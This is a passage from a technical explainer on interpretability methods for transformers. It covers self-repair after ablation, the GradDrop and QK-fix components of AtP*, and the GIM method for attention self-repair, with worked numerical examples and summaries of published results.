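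The amount of repair varies widely from one token to the next, even for the same head. Rushing and Nanda plotted four heads of Pythia-410M on 5,000 tokens each. Two of them, 22.11 and 20.6, showed clear repair on average, but on individual tokens it ranged from almost none to more than the head had contributed, in which case the model's prediction improved without the head. Another head, 20.14, had large direct contributions that had no clear relation to the effect of ablating it.

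Self-repair that varies between prompts is a problem for any detector that averages over them. A head whose removal is fully repaired on half the prompts and not at all on the rest gets the same average as one whose removal is half repaired on every prompt. Averaging absolute values, as Kramár and colleagues do for gradient estimates, doesn't distinguish these two heads either. A researcher would have to look at how the repair is distributed over prompts.

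Averaging over all tokens also dilutes rare but important contributions. A head that adds 1.0 to the correct logit on 2% of tokens, and nothing on the others, averages 0.02. Selecting the tokens where the head contributes most avoids this, but it also favors tokens that other components predict strongly, where LayerNorm's repair tends to be greatest. Figures from the top 2% may therefore overstate how much repair happens in general.

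Rushing and Nanda don't think self-repair severely damages circuit discovery. A researcher only has to decide whether a component belongs in the circuit, and a few components usually matter so much more than the rest that they stay near the top even when self-repair greatly reduces their scores. This argument is reasonable for ordinary text, where repair is incomplete, but less reassuring for a narrow task such as IOI, where ablating all three name movers barely changes the output. Rushing and Nanda accept that repair can be complete in some settings. They also warn that borderline components may be misclassified if repair is much stronger for some than for others.

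### Is self-repair an artefact of ablation?

An ablation can produce activations that never occur on real input, so the repair that follows may reveal little about how the model normally works. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that self-repair was intentional. They became more cautious after the LayerNorm result, because that repair seems to be a side effect of how an ablation changes the norm of the residual stream.

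The choice of ablation can affect the rescaling. In Pythia-160M, replacing the output of head 11.2 with zero made LayerNorm amplify the remaining contributions on every token examined, while replacing it with the head's output on other text did so on 91% of them. But for at least one head in the last layer of GPT-2 small, all the ablations changed the scaling by similar amounts.

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) ask how much of an ablation's measured damage is artificial. They distinguish deletion, which removes the component's information about the prompt, from spoofing, which inserts misleading information. For example, replacing a name mover's output with its output from another sentence may push the model towards a name that isn't in the current one.

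To reduce spoofing, they replace the component's value with whichever constant keeps the ablated model's predictions closest to the intact model's. They find this constant by gradient descent, starting from the average activation. No other replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average, because the expected damage from a random replacement is an average over constants and can't be lower than the damage from the best constant.

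They compared the methods on the heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small in the IOI task. The table also gives Rushing and Nanda's results for head 11.2, and its last column shows how closely each method's ranking agreed with patching from a sentence with different names.

| Ablation | Tokens on which LayerNorm amplified the rest (head 11.2, Pythia-160M) | Damage under optimal ablation as a share of this method's (median component, IOI) | Rank correlation with patching (IOI) |
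|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 100% | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 98.75% | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 90.66% | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | – | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, spoofing therefore accounted for nearly nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation. Spoofing makes a component look more important than it is, while LayerNorm's rescaling can make it look less important, and zero ablation is prone to both artefacts. Optimal ablation is a better measure of what the model loses, but it doesn't correct for self-repair. It estimates how well the model could do without a component, so a head with a good backup should still get a low score.

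There is also evidence that much of the repair isn't an artefact. Head 10.7 suppresses copied words in the intact model on ordinary text, and after an ablation it responds in its usual way to a weaker prediction. The same is true of neurons that erase. Rushing and Nanda found that the backup name movers also sometimes copy names in the intact model when it runs on more varied text. These behaviours exist before ablation, although their strength afterwards may depend on the replacement value.

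Rushing and Nanda recommend either freezing LayerNorm's scaling during the experiment or avoiding zero ablation. Freezing the scaling prevents LayerNorm from rescaling, but later heads and neurons can still respond to the ablation.

### Why training might produce it

McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, even though a model never loses a head in normal use and spare capacity for that event seems to waste parameters. They suggest that gradient descent may occasionally break components during training, which would favor a network that could tolerate the loss, but they stress that this is conjecture.

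Rushing and Nanda prefer the iterative inference hypothesis, under which the residual stream holds a provisional guess at the next token and each layer refines it. Several heads may be able to do the same job, and the first one to do it also writes a signal that the job is done. If that head is ablated, the signal is missing and a later head does the job instead, so self-repair needs no special mechanism.

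As evidence, Rushing and Nanda added the output of head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium back into the stream that the head reads. The more they added, the smaller the head's direct contribution became. Other heads did the opposite and contributed more. The hypothesis also doesn't fit every kind of head. Their impression is that heads that look up the previous token, or continue a repeated sequence, aren't repaired.

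Fine-tuning may strengthen self-repair. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), the repair of name mover 9.9 grew steadily as the model trained further on IOI sentences, then shifted abruptly. The researchers suspect that dropout and a growing number of backup heads were responsible, but leave this for later work. They measured the absolute amount of repair, which could also rise because the head was contributing more.

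Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, look for the cause of self-repair in the training data. Text is hierarchical, in that a document has a topic and each passage gives separate evidence of it. They argue that different heads come to specialise in different pieces of this evidence, and that the heads partly duplicate one another because all of it bears on the same hidden topic.

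To test what produces self-repair, researchers trained small transformers on artificial sequences divided into segments. In one version, a hidden variable influenced every segment of a sequence, and the other version had no shared variable. Later layers compensated for ablated heads in the first kind of model and hardly at all in the second. When the researchers ablated whole layers instead, the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In a larger experiment, a model trained on text from a hierarchical grammar developed compensation, as did OLMo-1B, a language model trained on natural text. Compensation did not develop in a model trained on sequences where each token depended only on the few tokens before it.

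Rohweder and colleagues conclude that self-repair requires hierarchy, but their comparison doesn't support so strong a claim. Without a shared variable, the small model had no evidence to combine across segments, so it may have had less to repair. They also ablated by setting outputs to zero, the method most likely to change LayerNorm's scaling. Their theorem predicts that ablating one of two such specialised units will not, on average, lower the correct token's score, whereas repair in trained language models is usually incomplete.

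## GradDrop and the cancellation of direct and indirect effects

Later layers often remove part of what an earlier component has written. Erasure MLPs and copy-suppressing heads do this in the intact model. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* also cites a study by Patrawala and colleagues in which layers reduced the effect of the layers just before them. Attribution patching can miss a component whose output is partly removed, because its direct and indirect effects have opposite signs and a modest error in either can bring the estimated total close to zero.

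Kramár and colleagues identified this failure in March 2024 and proposed GradDrop to fix it. GradDrop is one of two changes that turn attribution patching into their method, AtP*. The other, the QK fix, deals with saturated attention weights. They call the false negatives caused by cancellation brittle, and a slightly different error would have given the component a visible score.

Most of the error is in the estimate of the indirect effect. A neuron's direct path to the logits is close to linear because it passes only through the final LayerNorm and a fixed matrix, while its indirect paths pass through the nonlinear functions of later layers. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) also traces most of attribution patching's error to the downstream network rather than to the patched component.

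### The gradient as a sum over paths

Each layer reads the residual stream and adds something to it, so a change in the stream can get past a layer in two ways, around it or through it. Suppose for a moment that the stream is a single number r. A layer turns r into r + f(r), which has slope 1 + f′(r). If f has slope p in one later layer and q in the next, the two layers together multiply a small change by

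(1 + p)(1 + q) = 1 + p + q + pq

The 1 is the path around both layers, p is the path through the first only, q the path through the second only, and pq the path through both. In a real model the slopes are matrices, but the expansion works in the same way. A component with m later layers has 2^m paths to the output, one for each set of layers that a path can go through. Multiplying each path's gradient by the activation difference splits the attribution patching estimate into one term per path:

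Î(n) = sum of Îₛ(n) over all sets s of later layers

The empty set gives the direct effect, and all the other sets together give the indirect effect.

Setting q to zero in the two-layer example leaves 1 + p. Both terms that pass through the second layer disappear, and the others stay as they were. The same is true in general. If the backward pass treats the gradient through layer ℓ as zero, the estimate becomes

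Î(n; ℓ dropped) = sum of Îₛ(n) over the sets s that do not contain ℓ

Dropping the gradient through a layer is equivalent to holding the layer's output at its clean value. A component in the first layer of a 36-layer model has about 34 billion paths to the output, but one backward pass adds up all the paths that remain, so there is no need to list them.

### Dropping each layer in turn

GradDrop runs this altered backward pass once for every layer and averages the sizes of the results. With L now standing for the number of layers, the score on one prompt pair is

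GradDrop score = 1/(L − 1) × sum over ℓ from 1 to L of |Î(n; ℓ dropped)|

Dropping the component's own layer removes all its paths, including the direct one, so one of the L terms in the average is always zero. Scaling the average by L/(L − 1) corrects for this, so a component with only a direct effect has exactly the same score as under attribution patching. GradDrop's name recalls dropout, but the method is not random.

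Suppose that a component in layer 1 of a 4-layer model has a direct effect of +1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.90 through layer 3. Its true total effect is 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, attribution patching gives 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value. GradDrop gives four estimates:

| Layer dropped | What remains | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 0 |
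| 2 | Both effects | 0.01 |
| 3 | The direct effect only | 1.00 |
| 4 | Both effects | 0.01 |

They add up to 1.02, so the score is 1.02/3 = 0.34. The component moves back up the ranking, but its effect is now overstated by a factor of 3.4. GradDrop hasn't corrected the error in the indirect effect, which is still estimated as −0.99 in every pass that includes it. The score is useful for choosing which components to verify, but not for estimating their effects. Kramár and colleagues evaluated it only for choosing components.

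Zhang and Wang describe AtP* as one of several fixes that use only the local curvature at the component. This fits the QK fix, which recomputes one nearby nonlinearity, but not GradDrop, which uses no curvature and alters the gradient through the whole downstream network. Their broader criticism still applies, because GradDrop does not make the estimate of the indirect effect more accurate.

How much GradDrop raises the score depends on the depth of the model. If the same component were in the first layer of Pythia-12B, which has 36 layers, and a single later layer opposed it, one term would be 1.00, one would be zero and the other 34 would be 0.01. The score would be 1.34/35 = 0.038. That is nearly four times the attribution patching estimate, compared with 34 times in the 4-layer model, and less than half of the true effect.

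### Three requirements and their assumptions

In an appendix, Kramár and colleagues set three requirements for GradDrop and argue, partly informally, that it should usually meet them.

One is that the score shouldn't be much smaller than the ordinary estimate, because GradDrop would then create false negatives of its own. Dropping a layer makes no difference to a component whose effect doesn't pass through it. If only k of the later layers matter, then

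GradDrop score ≥ (L − k − 1)/(L − 1) × |Î(n)|

The argument assumes that k is small, and the researchers cite earlier work on residual networks to support this. With 36 layers and k = 5, a component keeps at least 86% of its score. The assumption fails when a component's influence has to pass through a long chain of layers, because dropping any one of them blocks it. If the chain has 20 layers, the component keeps only 43% of its score. A strong component would likely stay above the cutoff, but a borderline one could fall below it.

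The score also shouldn't usually be much larger than the ordinary estimate, because inflated scores can produce false positives, which slow verification and can use up the budget before the researcher reaches a real component. The score is inflated only when individual paths make large contributions that mostly cancel out. For it to triple with 36 layers and k = 5, the absolute contributions of all the paths would have to add up to at least 15 times the net estimate. Kramár and colleagues think cancellation on this scale is possible but generally unlikely.

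But the direct and indirect effects can really cancel, and then the ordinary estimate is right. If the indirect effect in the example were truly −0.99, the component's total effect would be 0.01, as attribution patching estimates, but GradDrop would still give 0.34. GradDrop can't distinguish real cancellation from cancellation that appears only in the estimate. Later layers often erase what earlier ones write, so some components with high GradDrop scores will probably have almost no total effect. Ruling out each one takes one extra run.

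The third requirement is that a component that does suffer from cancellation should get a significantly higher score. Here the argument relies on a ratio that Kramár and colleagues call α:

α = (sum over later layers ℓ of |Î(n) − Î(n; ℓ dropped)|) / |Î(n) − direct part of Î(n)|

The numerator is how far the estimate moves when each layer is dropped, added up over the layers. The denominator is the size of the whole indirect effect. GradDrop raises the score if

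α × |direct part| > (2k + α) × |Î(n)|

In the 4-layer example, α and k are both 1, so the condition is 1.00 > 0.03. If every indirect path goes through just one layer, α is always at least 1. With longer paths, α can be smaller, though Kramár and colleagues consider this intuitively unlikely.

It may be more likely than they suggest, because more than one layer can erase the same signal. Suppose that two later layers each remove 90% of the component's signal that reaches them. The four paths contribute +1.00, −0.90, −0.90 and +0.81, which again add up to 0.01. Dropping either layer raises the estimate only to 0.10, because the other layer still erases most of the signal. α is then about 0.18. In a 36-layer model the score would be 0.015, only slightly above the original 0.01. Language models contain such pairs, for example the copy-suppressing heads 10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2 small.

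GradDrop also can't separate opposing effects that pass through the same layer. For example, layer 10 of GPT-2 small contains a name mover, head 10.0, and a head that works against it, 10.7. If an earlier component feeds both heads and their effects nearly cancel, dropping layer 10 removes both effects, and dropping any other layer doesn't separate them. Dropping one head at a time would separate them, but it requires a backward pass for every head instead of every layer.

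Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that these arguments are inconclusive and rely instead on their experiments, in which GradDrop always reduced the number of false negatives or left it unchanged.

### Evidence from Pythia-12B and Gemma

The most detailed evidence comes from a single prompt pair. Pythia-12B had to complete "City: Barcelona, Country:" with "Spain", and the contrasting prompt replaced Barcelona with Beijing. The researchers treated each MLP neuron at each token position as a separate component and compared its rank under attribution patching with its rank by true effect. Attribution patching ranked a few neurons with large effects very low, and GradDrop ranked them much higher.

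To check whether cancellation was responsible, they calculated a direct effect ratio for each neuron:

direct effect ratio = |direct effect| / |total effect|

A ratio well above 1 means that the indirect effect offsets most of the direct effect. For the three most significant false negatives that GradDrop corrected, the ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The median ratio among all neurons with a direct effect was 0.77.

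The first two fit the explanation well, assuming that a neuron's direct effect has the same sign as its total effect. At a ratio of 12.2, the indirect effect is −11.2 times the total, so overestimating it by only 9% would bring the estimate of the total effect to zero. At 5.35, the error would have to be 23%. At the median of 0.77, the indirect effect has the same sign as the direct one, so overestimating it would only make the sum larger.

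The ratio of 0 needs a different explanation, because a neuron with no direct effect has none to cancel. The neuron was probably at a token position before the last, where no neuron has a direct effect, which is also why the median over all neurons is 0. Most likely, two indirect effects opposed each other. Suppose a neuron in layer 1 of the 4-layer model contributes +1.00 through layer 2 and −0.99 through layer 3. Attribution patching again gives 0.01. Dropping layers 1 to 4 in turn gives 0, −0.99, +1.00 and 0.01, so the score is 2.00/3 = 0.67.

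The increase in the neuron's score itself shows that the gradient contributions cancelled, because dropping a layer can turn a near-zero estimate into a large one only if the paths through that layer were offsetting the rest. It doesn't show how closely the true effects cancelled. GradDrop is thus more general than the account of direct and indirect effects that motivated it, and the direct effect ratio detects only some of the cases that GradDrop can repair.

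Three neurons on one prompt pair are weak evidence. Kramár and colleagues don't report how many high-ratio neurons attribution patching ranked correctly, so it is unclear how often a high ratio leads to a miss. For attention components on the same prompt pair, most of the improvement came from the QK fix.

A later test found much less benefit. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, used three layers of Gemma-2-9B, each with 14,336 neurons, and 30 prompts for each of three tasks. They picked roughly 256 neurons per layer to measure exactly, either by the attribution patching ranking or by the AtP* ranking, and left the others at their ordinary estimates. The QK fix applies only to queries and keys, so for neurons the difference between the rankings comes from GradDrop. The errors below are totals over a layer, as a percentage of the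 total true effect:

| Task | Error, attribution patching ranking | Error, AtP* ranking | Runtime with AtP* |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 1.292% | 1.286% | 1.3 times as long |
| Factual completion | 1.725% | 1.721% | 2.1 times as long |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.909% | 0.898% | 1.6 times as long |

This comparison measures average error rather than missed neurons, but rescuing even one neuron among 14,336 can affect that average. If a neuron carries 1% of its layer's total effect and its estimate is ten times too small, rescuing it in just one of the 90 combinations of prompt and layer would lower the average error by 0.01 percentage points, about as much as the largest improvement in the table. Such rescues must have been rare, unless the new ranking displaced other neurons that mattered as much. Few of the largest effects were left to find anyway, since Zhang and colleagues report that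 verification by the ordinary ranking already found nearly all of the top ten.

### Cancellation across prompts

Effects can also cancel between prompts, which is why attribution patching averages absolute values over prompt pairs. Kramár and colleagues measure this kind of cancellation with a ratio:

cancellation ratio = 1 − |sum of effects over prompt pairs| / (sum of |effects| over prompt pairs)

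The ratio is 0 if all the effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. For effects of +0.50 and −0.40, it is 1 − 0.10/0.90 = 0.89. The researchers calculated the ratio on IOI for several model sizes and report that effects frequently cancel across prompts, but they did not test how many false negatives this would cause.

Small errors distort the result here, as they do with paths. If the correct values are +0.5 and −0.4 and the estimates are +0.45 and −0.44, each estimate is off by only 10%, but their average is 0.005 instead of 0.05. Averaging the absolute values gives 0.445, close to the correct 0.45.

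This protects the quantity from error but also changes it. The paper's formal definition of a component's true contribution takes the absolute value after averaging, which gives 0.05 in this example. According to an appendix, however, the researchers average the magnitudes, which gives 0.45. Averaging the magnitudes suits a search for components that take part in a behaviour, while the formal definition suits a search for those that consistently push the output one way.

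Taking absolute values for each prompt pair doesn't prevent cancellation across paths, because attribution patching has already summed the paths on that pair. If they sum to 0.01, the absolute value is still 0.01. GradDrop therefore takes an absolute value for each combination of prompt pair and dropped layer. This matters for neurons like the one with a ratio of 0. In the example with two indirect effects, averaging the four estimates with their signs would give 0.02/3, or about 0.007, so the neuron would be missed again.

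Although the two kinds of cancellation are separate, averaging over many prompts makes GradDrop less useful. Kramár and colleagues found that cancellation across paths tends to depend on the particular prompt pair. An estimate falls close to zero only when the error almost exactly offsets the true effect, which seldom happens on every pair. Suppose a component has a true effect of 0.10 on each of 100 pairs, and cancellation reduces its estimate to 0.01 on ten of them. Its average estimate is still 0.091, so GradDrop isn't needed to detect it. The researchers recommend AtP* for single prompt pairs, but leave out GradDrop when averaging over many.

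This advice is less safe if a component is misestimated in the same way on every prompt. Zhang and colleagues found that a component's error tends to recur across prompts of one task, and that four components accounted for 80% of the total error in GPT-2. A recurring error hides a component only if it is about as large as the component's true effect, but in that case averaging won't reveal the component. A plausible cause of such an error is a head that reliably erases another's output.

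Averaging can also hide a component that matters on very few prompts, such as one that responds to a single name in the IOI task. Kramár and colleagues saw a few such components. Neither absolute values nor GradDrop can help here, because no effects are cancelling.

### The cost of the extra backward passes

GradDrop needs L backward passes in addition to the passes that attribution patching already uses. It needs no extra forward passes, because every backward pass starts from the same stored activations. The number of passes doesn't depend on the number of components.

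Kramár and colleagues note that reusing intermediate results reduces the L backward passes to (L + 1)/2. A backward pass runs from the output to the first layer, so dropping layer ℓ changes nothing until the pass reaches that layer. The computation can therefore branch off from an ordinary backward pass at that point and cover only the ℓ − 1 layers below. Over all values of ℓ, the branches cover L(L − 1)/2 layers, equivalent to (L − 1)/2 full passes. Adding the ordinary pass they share gives (L + 1)/2, which for Pythia-12B is 18.5 passes instead of 36.

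This takes a fixed amount of compute for each prompt pair, which is small compared with patching every neuron in a large model, but it has no benefit if no component's direct and indirect effects cancel. With more prompt pairs, the total compute grows proportionally and the benefit shrinks.

Kramár and colleagues also leave GradDrop out when they score the connections between components instead of the components themselves. Multiplying the terms for every pair of components takes the most computation in this method, and GradDrop can increase much of that work by a factor of (L + 1)/2. GradDrop is also less necessary here because each connection has its own score. If a component's effects through two later components cancel, both connections can still rank high.

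### Whether GradDrop offsets self-repair

Kramár and colleagues suggest that GradDrop probably also compensates for self-repair to some degree, because one of its terms leaves out the layer that does the repair. The self-repaired component in the earlier comparison of failures had a direct effect of −3.00 and an indirect effect of +2.95. If it is in layer 1 of a 4-layer model and the repair comes from layer 3, the four estimates have sizes of 0, 0.05, 3.00 and 0.05, and the score is 1.03 instead of 0.05.

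This works only if the repair shows up in the gradient. It does for erasure, where a later layer removes a roughly constant share of what an earlier one adds, as in the nearly linear response that McGrath and colleagues measured. It doesn't when a backup head responds only to a large disruption. As Nanda pointed out, attribution patching may then already rank the main component high. In that case, GradDrop has no cancellation to remove. GradDrop also can't block the part of the repair that comes from the final LayerNorm, because it doesn't drop that step.

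A greater difficulty is that GradDrop can flag a self-repaired component, only for the usual verification step to discard it. A researcher who sees the score of 1.03 will check the component by activation patching, find an effect of −0.05, and dismiss it as a false positive. Keeping the component would require a different test, such as measuring its direct effect or patching it while holding later layers at their clean outputs. A high GradDrop score followed by a near-zero patching effect could signal that such a test is needed, although Kramár and colleagues don't propose this.

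## Attention weights that saturate or compensate for one another

GradDrop recovered a few neurons on the Barcelona prompt pair, but most of the false negatives among attention components came from the softmax that turns a head's scores into attention weights. The softmax can hide an important component in two ways. A weight may be so close to 0 or 1 that a small change in the query or key hardly moves it, although the full patch would. The gradient estimate is then wrong, and the QK fix in AtP* corrects it. Alternatively, several positions may carry the same information, so that a head that attends less to one attends more to the others and its output barely changes. Patching one position at a time then also gives a small effect, and researchers disagree about whether a method should report anything else.

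### Why a saturated weight hides a query or key

The dot product of a query and a key is an attention score a, and the softmax converts the scores for one query into weights:

s_j = exp(a_j) / (sum over all positions k of exp(a_k))

If a patch changes a single key, only one score changes for each query. The weight on that position follows an S-shaped curve as the score changes, nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

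Suppose a head attends almost entirely to one position on the clean prompt, with a weight of 0.9975, and the contrasting key lowers that position's score by 8. The weight falls to 0.12, a change of −0.88. At the starting point, the slope of the weight with respect to the score is 0.9975 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.0025, so a first-order estimate predicts a change of only −0.02, which is 44 times too small. The estimate is also too small when the head ignores a position on the clean prompt but would attend to it on the contrasting one.

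Only queries and keys feed directly into this curve. While the weights stay fixed, the head's output is exactly linear in its values.

### The QK fix

A patch on a query or key reaches the rest of the model only through the attention weights. Kramár and colleagues therefore compute the change in the weights exactly and use the gradient only for what comes after. For a query n,

estimate = sum over positions k of (patched weight_k − clean weight_k) × ∂L/∂(weight_k)

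If raising the weight in the example from 0 to 1 would raise the output by 2, and the other positions contribute nothing, the fix gives −0.88 × 2 = −1.76, while attribution patching gives −0.04. The fix still linearises the later layers, so its estimate can be wrong if the head's output changes enough to move a later neuron into or out of a flat region.

For queries, the fix takes about as much computation as the attention step of an ordinary forward pass. A query affects only the weights at its own position, so the researcher can combine all the contrasting queries with the clean keys in one computation. Each row of weights is then the same as if only that row's query had changed.

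Keys are harder because each key affects the attention weights of every later query. Swapping all the keys at once would mix their effects, so the simple method recomputes the weights separately for each key. With T tokens, this means recomputing about T² weights for each of the T keys, so the computation grows as T³. Kramár and colleagues describe a version whose computation grows only as T².

The saving is possible because changing one score has a simple effect on the rest of its row. If the score at position t changes by d, the new weight there is

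s_t′ = s_t exp(d) / (1 − s_t + s_t exp(d))

and all the other weights in the row grow or shrink by a common factor, so there is no need to compute them one by one. Write g_k for the gradient on weight k, and ḡ for the average of these gradients over the row, weighted by attention. The whole row then contributes

(s_t′ − s_t) × (g_t − ḡ) / (1 − s_t)

to the key's estimate. The average ḡ is the same for every key, so each pair of query and key takes a fixed number of steps. For a 1,024-token prompt, this is about a million pairs per head instead of a billion recomputed weights. (The division needs care when s_t is very close to 1, which is exactly the saturated case.) Correcting all the queries and keys together costs less than two forward passes. Combining the fix with GradDrop adds little, because the changes in the weights stay the same whichever layer is dropped, and only the gradients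 on them differ.

Kramár and colleagues tested the QK fix on Pythia-12B with the Barcelona prompt, where attribution patching had ranked many important queries and keys far too low. For many of these, the patch changed some attention weight by a large amount, as one would expect if saturation had caused the low rankings. The fix removed most of the false negatives. Because it changes only the softmax step, this result is better evidence for saturation than the large weight changes alone. A different task might have fewer saturated heads.

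### Positions that hold the same information

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, describe a problem they call attention self-repair, which exact recomputation doesn't solve. This self-repair occurs inside the attention head as soon as one score changes, whereas in the forms that McGrath, Rushing and others studied, later components or the final LayerNorm respond to an ablation.

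If a head has weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 on three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0, its output is 0.90. Removing the first position redistributes its weight to the other two in proportion to their existing weights, which become 0.82 and 0.18, so the output falls by only 0.08. Removing the second position instead has the same effect. Removing both lowers the output by 0.90, to zero.

The gradient is small too. Edin and colleagues write the gradient of the output z with respect to one score as

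∂z/∂a_j = s_j × (sum over other positions k of s_k × (g_j − g_k))

Raising position j's score takes weight from the other positions, so the gradient on that score depends on how much more position j contributes per unit of weight than they do. The first two positions contribute equally, so moving weight between them has no effect. This leaves a gradient of 0.45 × 0.10 × (1 − 0) = 0.045, or equivalently 0.45 × (1 − 0.90). The gradient on the weight itself is 1, so the signal is lost in the backward pass through the softmax.

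They also prove a general bound. If all positions with a weight above some threshold ε have the same g, then for each of these positions

|∂z/∂a_j| ≤ ε × s_j × (sum over the remaining positions k of |g_j − g_k|)

In the example, ε = 0.10 gives exactly 0.045. The values themselves can differ in any way that doesn't affect the output being measured.

To first order, this is the same as saturation. If one position with a weight of 0.90 replaced the first two, the gradient on its score would be 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09, the sum of the two gradients in the example. The two cases differ under activation patching. Removing the single position would lower the output by 0.90, so a researcher would find it, but removing either of the pair lowers the output by only 0.08.

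Attention self-repair hides earlier components that influence where the head attends, such as one that writes to the key at the first position but not the second. It doesn't hide the head itself, because patching the head's whole output still shows its full effect. Comparing direct and total effects can't reveal this self-repair, because a key or an attention score has no direct effect on the logits.

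### What GIM changes in the backward pass

Edin and colleagues released the first version of their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), in May 2025. It makes three changes to the backward pass and leaves the forward pass unchanged. They mainly use it to score the connections between components, and it takes about as much compute as attribution patching.

During the backward pass, GIM recomputes the softmax in each attention layer with the scores divided by a temperature of 2, and uses the resulting flatter weights to calculate the gradient. In the example, the weights become 0.40, 0.40 and 0.19. The third position, the only one with a different value, gets more weight, so the gradient on each of the first two scores rises from 0.045 to 0.077. If all three positions had the same value, the gradient would be zero at any temperature, which would be correct because shifting attention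 between them could not change the output.

The gain is larger when the cancellation is more complete. With weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, the gradient rises about sixfold, from 0.005 to 0.031. These figures come from using the flatter weights in the ordinary softmax formula. The exact derivative at temperature 2 would also be divided by 2, which would cancel the gain in the first example and halve it in the second.

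The purpose is to estimate the effect of changing several scores together. The next table applies each method to the original example when a patch lowers a score by 4. Each figure for both positions together is the sum of the separate estimates for the two positions.

| Score lowered by 4 | True change | Ordinary gradient | QK fix, one key at a time | GIM's softmax change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First position only | −0.08 | −0.18 | −0.08 | −0.31 |
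| First and second positions | −0.76 | −0.36 | −0.16 | −0.62 |

When one key is patched, the QK fix is exact and GIM's estimate is the worst, at nearly four times too large. GIM's estimate is the closest when two keys are patched, and the QK fix then has the largest error. If the query is patched, the QK fix recomputes the whole row, because the query enters every score, and gives −0.76. But the QK fix corrects only the softmax that the patched query or key feeds into. Its estimate for a neuron or head several layers earlier still uses the ordinary gradient through every later softmax, whereas GIM changes the gradient through all of them.

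GIM treats LayerNorm's scaling factor as a constant in the backward pass. This leaves out the rescaling that Rushing and Nanda found, which the ordinary gradient includes, so the gradient still credits a component for what it adds to the residual stream.

Some steps in a transformer multiply two quantities that both depend on the same input. An attention score, for example, is a query times a key, and both come from the residual stream X. In Edin and colleagues' example, X = 3, the query is 4X = 12 and the key is 5X = 15, so the score is 180, and setting X to zero lowers it by 180. Multiplying the gradient by X gives an estimate of 3 × (4 × 15 + 12 × 5) = 360, twice the actual drop, because the gradient adds the effect through the query to the effect through the key, each computed with the other held fixed. GIM therefore halves the gradient where queries are multiplied by keys, where attention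 weights are multiplied by values, and in the MLP layers of models that multiply two projections of the stream, such as Llama. The rule comes from an earlier attribution method by Achtibat and colleagues.

Halving is exactly right here because the patch sets X to zero. If the contrasting prompt only lowers X from 3 to 2, the score falls from 180 to 80, a change of 100. The ordinary gradient predicts a change of 120, and the halved gradient predicts 60. In this simple case, halving improves the estimate only if the patch removes more than half of X, but most of the stream is often the same for two nearly identical prompts. Edin and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, that dividing by 2 is too coarse when a single component, which supplies only part of X, affects the query much more than the key.

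### How common attention self-repair is

Edin and colleagues looked for attention self-repair in instruction-tuned language models from the Gemma-2, Llama and Qwen-2.5 families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs came from six datasets for question answering, fact checking, sentiment classification and hate speech detection and averaged between 78 and 1,184 tokens.

They ranked attention weights by importance, the weight times its gradient, and kept the rows that contained one of the top 1%. They counted a row as self-repair if at least two of its positions had weights above 0.01 and the gradients on those weights were nearly equal, with a standard deviation below a tenth of the mean. Every input had such rows, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset.

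These counts depend on the thresholds, which the researchers say they chose only to get cases to plot. The counts also grow with input length and the number of heads, because every head has a row of weights for every token. Every input had some attention self-repair, but the counts alone don't show what share of the important rows it affects.

The researchers then tested the cases directly in Llama-3.2 1B on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. Removing the two largest scores together consistently changed the output by more than the sum of the two separate changes. The way the cases were selected partly guarantees this, because the softmax produces such a gap whenever two positions match and a third differs. But the experiment does show that the later layers don't cancel the gap. If three or more positions hold the same information, removing two still leaves another to compensate, so this test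 may understate the problem. GIM's softmax modification came closer to the joint effect than the ordinary gradient did, as in the table above.

### Which of the changes matters most

Edin and colleagues removed each of GIM's three changes in turn to isolate its effect. They tested scores on input tokens instead of circuits because this takes less computation, and they expect the results to carry over to circuits because both rely on the same gradients.

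They judged the scores by replacing tokens with a blank and measuring how far the output fell. Comprehensiveness is the average fall, as a fraction of the original output, when the highest-scored tokens are replaced first, and should be large. Sufficiency is the same measure when the lowest-scored tokens are replaced first, and should be small. The averages below, calculated from their results, cover five models and six datasets.

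| Version | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Full GIM | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without the softmax change | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Without the fixed normalisation | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Without halving at products | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The softmax change, which is the one meant for attention self-repair, makes little difference on average, although Edin and colleagues conclude that each change contributes meaningfully. The two changes they took from earlier work clearly do. Removing the softmax change lowered comprehensiveness in 17 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset and raised it in nine. The effect was sometimes large, as for Qwen-2.5 3B on the hate speech data, where comprehensiveness worsened from 0.63 to 0.50 and sufficiency from 0.51 to 0.91. Edin and colleagues had also chosen the temperature of 2 using one of the models and two of the datasets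 in this test, which would tend to favour the full method.

So attention self-repair may be common without much affecting which tokens score highest. It might matter more for circuits, where the scored components include those that write to individual keys, but an ablation on tokens can't show whether it does. The benefit of halving may also not carry over to circuits, because halving is most accurate when a patch removes most of the input, and swapping one name for another is a less drastic change than replacing a token with a blank.

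### The dispute over single heads

In June 2026, Zhang and Wang reported that GIM was significantly worse than plain attribution patching at estimating the effects of single attention heads on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. For each combination, they took the five heads with the largest effects under activation patching and measured each method's average error in estimating those effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. They also counted how many of the five heads each method found. The table gives four of the results. In the greater-than task, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should exceed 32.

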